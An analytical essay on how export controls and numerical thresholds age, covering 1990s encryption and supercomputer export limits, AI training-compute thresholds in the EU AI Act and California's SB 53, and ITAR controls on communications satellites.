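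When officials said they considered foreign supply, they meant the products on sale at the time of the decision, but companies worried about the products that would be on sale in a few years. Business software is hard to replace once a customer has built its work around it. The makers of Lotus Notes, an office program with built-in encryption, found that after about 200 people in a company had adopted it, use generally spread to the whole company. If a foreign firm adopted a non-American program first, the American maker might have lost that customer for good. On this view, a government that waits for proof of foreign availability will always loosen its controls too late. The argument is reasonable, but a lobbyist could make it about any product, and no survey of existing products could refute it.

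### The reversal

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to free encryption exports since 1996. The best known was the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, or SAFE. In 1997 it went through five House committees, two of which rewrote it to keep or strengthen the controls, and it never reached a floor vote. Its sponsor reintroduced it in February 1999, and 257 of the 435 members of the House signed on, a majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted. By late July, the same five committees had approved five conflicting versions.

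The Senate was considering a milder bill that would have lifted export controls on products with keys of up to 64 bits, allowed 128-bit exports to many kinds of buyer, and let an advisory board exempt products that had foreign equivalents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002) records a June 1999 hearing on the bill. Senator John Kerry, who had been cautious about loosening the controls, said there that he had changed his mind. He read out the figures from the new survey and concluded that the United States could no longer shape the market alone.

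William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, opposed the bill at the same hearing. He argued in his written statement that foreign availability was only one factor and should not rank above the others. The bill also went beyond what the administration would consider for the list of eligible products, buyers and countries. A Justice Department official warned that rapid decontrol would give terrorists and international criminals easy access to encryption that investigators could not break.

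Three months later, on September 16, Gore announced a policy that went further than the Senate bill. Under the rules that followed on January 14, 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to any private buyer outside the embargoed countries. They had to submit the product for a technical review, but could normally start shipping after 30 days. They could also export "retail" products, which are widely sold and which the customer cannot easily modify, to foreign governments. The rules no longer made key recovery a condition of export.

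In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption controls on trade among its members and with a group of close partners. The new American rules were again the stricter ones. On July 17 the Clinton administration announced that American companies could ship encryption products to any buyer, including governments, in the 15 EU countries and eight others as soon as they had notified the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration said the change was meant to coordinate American policy with the European rules.

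### Which explanation fits

The July 2000 change is an almost clear-cut example of competitive pressure. It came weeks after a rival's move and covered much the same countries, and no new risk assessment seems to have prompted it. The larger change of 1999 is harder to explain.

The most systematic evidence comes from Jarvis and Martin, who asked people involved in the 1990s debate why key escrow had failed. Most said the main reason was the industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products with escrowed keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought court rulings and public anger about privacy had mattered more.

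Some interviewees also doubted whether anyone had tested the industry's argument. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought customers abroad might have accepted escrow under some arrangements, such as keeping Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, but that nobody would have believed the NSA about what customers wanted. Jim Dempsey, who had worked for a digital rights group, said the argument became almost impossible to overcome, whether or not it was true. If they are right, the competitiveness argument prevailed even though officials had no good estimate of s.

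The sample is small. Jarvis and Martin requested 55 interviews and list eleven interviewees, who spoke in early 2021 about events more than twenty years earlier. Several had lobbied against the policy and might like to think they had won. Secrecy laws may still limit what former officials can say, as the researchers acknowledge. Jarvis and Martin also date the end of key escrow to about 1997 and don't try to explain why the export limits lasted another two years. The market argument probably mattered then too, since the same companies were making it to the same administration, but the interviews can't establish that.

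Diffie and Landau cover the final change and describe several other pressures, but they don't try to rank the causes. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports.

Open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write together and give away, was hard to control through export licenses because it often had no identifiable exporter. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. The government had already struggled with Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann that spread abroad soon after its release. Customs officials began investigating its export in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed its code as a book, in a typeface that computers could read easily, and the government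 didn't try to stop it.

This is evidence that the rule was unenforceable, at least for free software, but weaker evidence about why the rule changed. Most of the people Jarvis and Martin asked about PGP dismissed its influence on policy because it was too difficult for ordinary users. McConnell called it "background noise".

The courts also threatened the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued the State Department in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program online. A federal judge in California ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed. Other judges had rejected similar challenges, so the outcome in the Supreme Court was uncertain. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. After the new rules appeared,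 the government persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

The timing and one detail of the January 2000 rules suggest that foreign competition was not the only cause. The rules largely exempted code published free of charge, which an earlier draft had not done. Bernstein's case and the difficulty of policing open-source software explain this exemption much better than foreign competition does, because free programs have no sales to lose to foreign rivals.

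Distrust of the United States strengthened the commercial pressure. In April 1999, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network led by the United States and Britain that intercepted satellite and other commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that it spied for American companies. The American government denied passing secrets to its firms, but European governments nevertheless became keener to protect their communications, and their policies began to diverge from American policy within months of the Wassenaar agreement.

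The Defense Department had its own reason to want change. It hoped to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not export. The intelligence agencies may also have lost some enthusiasm for the controls. In public, officials had defended them mainly as a way to catch terrorists and drug dealers, so their proposals had drifted towards access by court order, which helped the police but did little for agencies that wanted to scan foreign traffic in bulk.

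Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, which helps explain why the policy changed in September 1999. The number of foreign products had been rising for years and did not jump that summer. Between Reinsch's testimony and Gore's announcement, however, the SAFE bill cleared its committees and the election came closer. By acting before Congress did, the administration also avoided a statute that would have limited its power to restore the controls.

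But foreign competition was also part of why Congress had become a threat. Kerry cited it when he changed sides, as did many of the bill's supporters. Most plausibly, foreign products and the fear of more of them won the bill its majority, and the bill and the election determined when the administration loosened the controls. Without foreign rivals, the courts might still have freed published code, but the administration probably would not have freed commercial products when it did.

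The least convincing explanation is that officials reassessed the danger. The Justice Department's warnings in June 1999 were as strong as ever. But some officials came to see foreign substitution as a security problem in itself. Reinsch told Jarvis and Martin that if people were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than one the government knew nothing about. American exporters, unlike foreign companies, had to show their products to the government before selling them. In the break-even model, that lost knowledge is part of g, the harm from helping foreign industry grow.

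### What survived

The government kept that source of knowledge, because most products still needed a technical review before their first export and companies had to report many of their sales afterwards. Between January and September 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration processed 680 review requests covering 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits. It classed 65% of them as retail.

The government also continued to restrict sales to some customers. Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to governments outside the group of 23 countries, and the embargo on the seven other countries remained. High-end routers and other equipment for large networks did not qualify as retail. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems are the main target of American interception, so these limits protected what the NSA valued most. In fiscal year 2000, however,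 the bureau processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37% fewer than the year before, and denied only nine.

The export limits had been loosened by regulation, which meant a later administration could bring them back, so privacy groups kept asking Congress for a statute. The first serious test came within two years, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea.

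## Numerical limits that technology outgrows: fast computers and AI training

Faster computers made the 40-bit and 56-bit limits on encryption keys obsolete. The United States also limited exports of computers, and had to keep raising those limits as computers got faster.

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons and missiles, but they also forecast the weather and run company databases. The government separated the dangerous machines from the rest by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the Commerce Department's formula, a 64-bit calculation counted as one operation and a 32-bit calculation as two-thirds of one. A chip that could finish one 64-bit and two 32-bit calculations on each tick of its clock scored 1 + 2 × 2/3, or 7/3, per tick. At a billion ticks a second, it scored about 2,333 MTOPS. When several processors shared one memory,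 the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. An exporter could calculate the score from the design without running the machine. But the score was a theoretical maximum, and GAO cautioned that it did not measure how well a given machine would handle a given problem.

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The table shows the limits for "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Its first two rows give the general level before the tiers existed. The last column gives a rough estimate for a fast Intel PC chip of the time, based on clock speeds and the formula.

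| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | One fast PC chip (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 | 195 | 100 |
| In force by 1995 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Policy of January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 450 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1,900 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 2,300 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3,500 |
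| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 4,700 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | same | |

Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, while the speed of a single chip rose only about tenfold. Much of the difference came from manufacturers putting more chips in each machine. A server with eight of the 1999 chips scored about 8,000 MTOPS by the formula, which was over the 7,000 limit. Businesses bought such servers to run websites, so the unchanged limit now restricted a mass-market product. In the break-even model, this raises c, the sales that a country's own firms lose.

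### Where a speed limit can be defended

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) gave the government a method for choosing the numerical limit for computers. The Clinton administration relied on this Stanford study when it loosened the restrictions, and GAO later criticised the study's evidence.

The method starts from three premises. There must be important military problems that nobody can solve properly without a fast computer. Some country of concern must have the scientists and the armed forces to pursue those problems. And fast computers must have features that make it possible to control them. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer restated these premises in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), when they repeated the exercise.

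The first and third premises each set a bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machines that a government can no longer control, perhaps because they are small, cheap and sold by the thousand through dealers. The upper bound is the minimum speed a dangerous use requires. A defensible limit lies between the two. A limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without keeping the machines from anyone, and a limit above the upper bound leaves some machines fast enough for the dangerous use unrestricted.

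According to GAO, the 1995 study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security uses sat at about 7,000 or at 10,000 and above. By the study's projection, controls could soon do little to protect the uses at about 7,000, but a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 could still protect the rest. The civilian limit rose above that range in July 1999, to 12,300.

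Once the lower bound passes the upper one, no number works for that use. A higher limit may still restrict the most demanding uses, because different uses need different speeds, but someone has to identify those uses. GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. Without that information, nobody could tell whether raising the limit gave up valuable protection or only protection that had already been lost.

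The lower bound was also uncertain. GAO objected that the 1995 study offered too little evidence that machines at the stated speeds were really beyond control, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with faster computers. Goodman and his colleagues reasonably replied to the second objection that the government had not collected the data.

### Many small computers in place of one large one

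The formula worked only if a buyer who wanted a fast computer bought it as a single machine. By the late 1990s, a laboratory could buy dozens of ordinary PCs, connect them with network cables and use free software to split a problem among them. Commerce's rules did not add up the ratings of computers linked by a local network, so a cluster of 100 machines, each rated at 2,000 MTOPS, counted as 100 legal exports. The buyer could also add machines later from any shop.

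Clusters run slower than their combined processor speed suggests when the parts of a problem depend closely on one another, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Clusters therefore did not replace every supercomputer. But in a December 2000 report, GAO concluded that the export controls were ineffective because they covered individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from linking weaker ones. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

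The government then raised the limit twice more before changing the unit of measurement. The Bush administration justified the January 2002 increase by arguing that foreign suppliers would sell large systems if American companies didn't, according to IT World Canada. In its report to Congress, the administration predicted that large numbers of fast computers would reach the market within months, mostly machines that could hold 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO called for "more thorough analysis" in the title of its review.

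This was a foreign availability argument, but foreign manufacturers could build the machines because Intel sold its American processors around the world. At least by 2002, the rule's main problem therefore seems to have been enforcement rather than foreign competition. GAO's earlier finding that American makers had lost no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3 supports this reading. American computer makers certainly wanted higher limits, but they needed them mainly because their own ordinary products had exceeded the existing one.

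The weighted teraflop, the new unit introduced in 2006, was meant to separate specialised machines from ordinary ones. It counted each trillion 64-bit calculations per second as 0.9 if they came from a vector processor, a type of chip found mostly in purpose-built supercomputers, and as 0.3 if they came from any other processor. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed 2.5 trillion calculations per second from ordinary chips but only 0.83 trillion from vector chips. This targeted specialised machines better, but the limit still had to rise, and by 2016 it was 12.5, almost 17 times the starting value. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found that, even with the new unit, the president's case for the limit still fell short of what a 1998 law required.

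This was foreseeable by 1991, when an appendix to the National Academies report on export controls called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying the limits to the performance of current machines.

### Training compute in AI laws

Several AI laws rely on a similar number, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They do so because models have generally become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them, and because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The two best-known thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

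| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What crossing it triggers | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The developer must publish a transparency report. If its yearly revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
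| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object | The state legislature |

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) describe a third use of such a threshold, in a US export rule that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule.

California nearly let officials change the numerical limit by regulation. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. An early version of SB 53 would have given the state's attorney general a similar power. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The final law requires the California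 Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### How much the same capability costs a year later

MTOPS limits went out of date because hardware improved. Training thresholds face that problem too, and developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

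Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises at that rate while C stays the same, F must fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

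So a capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama families gave different values of k, and the range runs from no gain at all to a 50-fold gain each year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Never |
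| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models, and it leaves out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output. A developer who distils someone else's model may need less compute than the table suggests.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), a member of Anthropic's staff confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises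 tasks and receives rewards for success. California's definition also counts that stage. On these figures, some of the most capable models of 2026 were not "frontier models" under California law.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have crossed the threshold. If one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer with duties under the law. A competitor that never trained such a large model would have no such duties, even if its models were as capable as Anthropic's smaller ones. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, but by Ho and colleagues' central estimate it is only 15 months behind.

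In the computer study's terms, the two bounds on an AI threshold are moving towards each other. Cheaper chips raise the lower bound, which is the amount of compute that is too common to control, while better methods reduce the upper bound, which is the amount that a dangerous model needs. If the upper bound is 10^26 and falls sixfold a year, and the lower bound is 10^24 and triples each year, the ratio between them shrinks 18-fold a year and the bounds meet in about 19 months. (The 10^24 and the tripling are invented.)

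### Harmless models above the line, dangerous ones below it

A fixed threshold can thus catch more and more harmless products, as the MTOPS limits did, or miss dangerous ones that fall below it. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse.

Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 AI models to exceed the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

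This failure has already become a political argument. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller developers, and put the leading models at around 10^27 operations, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). His argument is about competition between domestic companies rather than with foreign rivals.

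Sacks is probably right that a 10^25 threshold will catch many ordinary companies in time. But Kaplan's figures, which came out four days later, suggest that a 10^27 threshold would have exempted most of what Anthropic released in 2026. Because compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, the same threshold can burden startups it should exempt and still miss models it should cover.

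As with export controls, though, legislators face pressure mostly to loosen the thresholds. Companies caught by a threshold will lobby against it, but nobody, except perhaps a competitor still above it, has a commercial reason to complain that a dangerous model falls below it. Every change to the tier 3 computer limit between 1996 and 2002 raised it, and AI thresholds will probably rise too unless somebody has the job of looking for dangerous models they miss.

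### Scheduled updates, capability tests and company size

**Scheduled updates** at least force someone to review the threshold. The simplest kind needs no new decision, because the law ties the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a rule solves the first failure, and would have spared computer makers a decade of lobbying, but it doesn't solve the second. A model that was dangerous at 10^26 operations remains dangerous after the largest run reaches 10^28, yet the rule would stop covering it. Updates meant to track danger would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year, and the rule would soon cover much of the industry. California's yearly review could recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but the legislature has to act on the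 recommendation.

**Capability tests** measure what the law is concerned about. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* by Caputo (2025) gives one reason to prefer them. Laws rely on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but companies have turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. However, a developer can add up planned operations in advance but can't test a model until it exists. Tests are also hard to do well, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring capabilities relevant to AI R&D is becoming more difficult.

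OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it avoids part of the efficiency problem, but it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as the limit on single computers left buyers free to build clusters. He would test the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and he would also place outside evaluators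 inside the laboratories.

**Limits by company size** address Sacks's objection most directly. California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small startups, first at $100 million and then, as the bill's opponents pressed for changes, at $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and better algorithms don't make the test obsolete, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A small firm, or a foreign laboratory with little revenue, can train a model as capable as last year's best. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The $5 million test has the same weakness as a compute threshold, since the cost of training a given model falls as methods and chips improve.

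The remedies work better together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models for closer review, and then choosing safeguards based on tests and risk assessments. The threshold must be low enough to miss few dangerous models, so it will also catch many harmless ones. Developers of the harmless models will tolerate this only if the first duty is light, such as notifying the regulator and running a short test. The EU attaches most of its duties to the compute threshold, although a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

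## Buyers who avoid the restricted supplier: communications satellites

American presidents could raise the limit on computer exports by changing a rule, but they could not ease the controls on communications satellites that way because Congress had written them into a statute. Those controls lasted until 2014. Congress aimed the law at China, but it also deterred customers in friendly countries and gave European manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts.

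### From Chinese rockets to the Munitions List

The United States began regulating satellites as munitions in 1976. Sending a satellite to a foreign launch site counts as an export, so American makers needed permission to use foreign rockets. President Reagan allowed launches on European rockets in 1984 and on Chinese ones, which were relatively cheap, in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Congress banned Chinese launches unless the president declared each one in the national interest. Nine American satellites had nevertheless flown on Chinese rockets by 1994, according to *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* (Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues, 2012). The government moved some satellite technology to the Commerce Department's more lenient list in 1992, and President Clinton moved the remaining communications satellites there in 1996.

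That same year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite from the American company Loral. As Hoffner (2020) recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover further launches. The Chinese launch company invited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and several other Western firms to review the failure, but no US officials took part. The Defense Department later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause. This alarmed Congress because satellite launch rockets are closely related to long-range missiles.

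The Commerce Department had approved Loral's and Hughes's work with the Chinese, but it had authority only over the satellites. Rockets had stayed on the Munitions List. Loral eventually paid the government $20 million, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

In 1998 Congress ordered all satellites and their parts back onto the Munitions List from March 1999 and removed the president's power to take them off. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites and related items became the only dual-use goods that American law required officials to treat as arms. The new law only partly addressed the offence that prompted it. The engineers had given away knowledge about rockets, which the State Department already controlled, but the law did let the department oversee the satellite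 projects in which engineers shared such knowledge.

### How a single part could block a sale

After 1999, the State Department's rules for the Munitions List, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered satellites and every part made for them. A part stayed under these rules even when a foreign company built it into something else. If a French manufacturer used one American connector, it needed American permission to send the finished satellite to a third country, however little the connector was worth. Commerce's rules, by contrast, normally exempt foreign products if American parts make up less than 25% of their value. The two departments found that no other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way.

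Suppose the French manufacturer expects a profit of $20 million on a satellite and can save $100,000 by choosing the American part. The part is a bad bargain if it adds more than a 0.5% chance of losing the sale. (These numbers are invented.)

The State Department refused only about 1% of American space companies' applications between 2003 and 2006, and an even smaller share of those for allied countries, though a customer who wanted a cheap Chinese launch could expect a refusal. Delays could also lose sales. Before a company could even discuss technical details with a foreign customer, it needed an agreement that took 106 days to approve on average in 2006, twice as long as in 2003.

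Manufacturers can respond with "design-out", choosing parts from places with less burdensome export rules. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained nothing from the Munitions List and could fly on any country's rocket. The first was launched from China in April 2005. The European Space Agency supported the same approach for individual parts. It commissioned a redesign that replaced American components with French ones in a star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a satellite is pointing.

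Foreign encryption firms mostly filled orders that American firms could not take. When buyers design out American parts, American firms also lose orders that the government would have approved. In the break-even model, these lost sales to allies increase c, the cost of the restriction. Design-out can also raise s, the share of supply that the target finds elsewhere, because a European company that learns to make a part for its own satellites can also sell it to other countries.

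### What companies said they had lost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of export controls to American space companies. The Commerce Department sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 companies and business units, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of problems with ITAR licences, mainly slow processing. This was about 17% of their foreign sales but only 1% of their total revenue, since they sold more than 90% of their output at home.

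The figure leaves out contracts that companies never bid for, so it may be too low. It may also be too high, because companies that wanted looser rules supplied it and the survey didn't ask customers why they had bought elsewhere. The evidence is stronger that small suppliers bore the heaviest burden. Complying with export rules cost makers of simple components and materials 6% to 8% of their foreign sales, compared with about 1% for companies that sold finished satellites and services.

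The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) drew on a survey answered by 3,780 organizations. Of these, 995 exported space products or services under the controls, and about a third of those exporters said they had lost sales to foreign competitors as a result. Each chose a range for its losses between 2009 and 2012. The ranges add up to between $988 million and $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. The 2007 survey had produced a higher figure, $588 million a year, from far fewer companies. The two surveys used different questions, but their results don't show that losses were growing.

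In the later survey, 257 respondents said that American rules had led foreign customers to design out or avoid American products, and 223 said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free alternatives. One company called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Another turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them, although the customer had said they didn't.

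### How far the American share fell

Both reports also cite the American share of the world's revenue from making satellites, which fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The fall is smaller on some other measures in the Air Force Research Laboratory's report:

| American share of | Before the 1999 change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
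| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |

Geostationary satellites are large and expensive, and stay above one point on the equator. In the late 1990s American firms had also built dozens of smaller, low-orbit satellites for the telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar. Once those companies had launched their networks, the American share of launches was bound to drop, whatever the export rules were. Leaving out the low-orbit satellites roughly halves the fall in the American share, from 19 percentage points to 10.

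Individual lost orders are better evidence than market shares, and The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) lists several. In 2003 Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab governments, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared export delays. Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium for a satellite after tiring of the paperwork. Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American export rules since 1999.

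The article estimates that American makers had lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion in all, at least half of it in Chinese orders. Congress had meant to restrict China's access to American satellites, so only the other losses were unintended.

### Where the $21 billion came from

A much larger figure, $21 billion, became common in the debate. It comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the association originally estimated that the 1999 change had cost satellite manufacturers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009. The association's president, Marion Blakey, gave the rounded figure for the same period in a 2012 article for Breaking Defense.

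The $21 billion is therefore a total, although some outlets have reported it as a yearly loss. It could not be a yearly loss, because the world's satellite makers together never took in more than $12.4 billion in any year from 1996 to 2006.

Even the total is probably too high. If American makers had kept 63% of world revenue after 1998, they would have earned about $14 billion more by the end of 2006 than they did. At the same rate, the gap would have reached about $20 billion by 2009. That is so close to the association's number that the association may have blamed export controls for the whole fall in market share. Companies reported losses of $588 million a year in the 2007 survey, which would come to about $6.5 billion over the same eleven years.

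### Hoffner's rebuttal

Hoffner argues that ITAR-free satellites were never pushing American manufacturers out of the market. His most striking evidence is that the American share of revenue recovered while ITAR still applied. The share was returning to its earlier level by 2009, and in 2013, a year before the reform took effect, it reached 69%, the highest on record. Advocates of reform had almost always ended their charts in 2008.

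This rules out the claim that ITAR had put the industry into permanent decline. It is weaker evidence that foreign customers came back, because the revenue figures include government satellites, and the US government buys mostly from American companies. A few expensive military launches could raise the American share even if no foreign customer had returned. Hoffner also accepts that the share might have been even higher without ITAR.

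He also objects to the comparison's starting point. The industry's figures record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Most satellites launched in 1996–1998 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR was also in force. If American companies did so well under ITAR then, it is hard to blame ITAR for what happened later.

But the earlier controls were milder. The government had already moved some satellite technology to the Commerce Department in 1992, as Dwyer and colleagues note, and the president could still move more. The delay between order and launch, however, supports Hoffner in another way. The American share had dropped to about 40% by 2001, and many of the satellites launched that year must have been ordered before the new law took effect in March 1999.

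The telecommunications crash is another rival explanation for the fall in the American market share. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. The crash hit important customers of American manufacturers, so it could have lowered the American share, whereas a general slump would have reduced everyone's sales without changing market shares. The smaller drop in the American share of geostationary satellites suggests that Hoffner is largely right about this.

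He also points out that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time of the reform. Thales Alenia Space, which by then included Alcatel's satellite business, had given up the product line by 2013. Its best-known ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, turned out to contain controlled American parts. SpaceNews reported that in August 2013 the company said American suppliers had been mislabelling their parts since about 2000. One of them, Aeroflex, shipped 100 chips customized for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003, and the satellites then flew on Chinese rockets. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine for this and many other violations, SpaceNews reported, though the government suspended half of it.

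The European industry relied more on American parts than its advertising suggested, and some controlled parts were getting past the export controls. Designing out American parts could still hurt American companies, because a customer who chose a Spacebus to escape ITAR had turned down an American satellite. The product line may also have disappeared for reasons other than a lack of demand. Earlier in 2013 Thales had blamed the State Department for trying to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR, but it later changed its account and blamed its suppliers.

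Finally, Hoffner argues that Europe and China would have built up their satellite industries anyway, for the sake of security, jobs and technology. He asks why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s if ITAR was the cause. The 2007 survey partly supports him, since European protectionism was the most common answer American companies wrote in when asked what made foreign products competitive. Still, it is hard to see why the European Space Agency would have replaced American components in an existing star tracker if the export rules had not been a problem.

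Because of the export rules, American companies evidently lost some orders, probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the companies' own estimates are right, the rules account for about a third of the revenue they lost from the fall in their market share. The telecommunications crash and European industrial policy could explain much of the rest.

### Why the reform left out China

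Bills to loosen the satellite controls failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004. In 2009 the House passed another, which died in the Senate. Congress then used Section 1248 of a defence act to ask the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of changing the controls. Their final report, known as the Section 1248 report and published in April 2012, concluded that ordinary communications satellites and the less capable imaging satellites were no longer critical to national security, and that buyers could get them from other countries.

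The case for loosening restrictions on sales to friendly countries was easy to make. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% of them without conditions and refused or returned only 0.3%. The security benefit of restricting those sales (b in the break-even model) was close to zero, but the companies still had to pay for the delay and paperwork.

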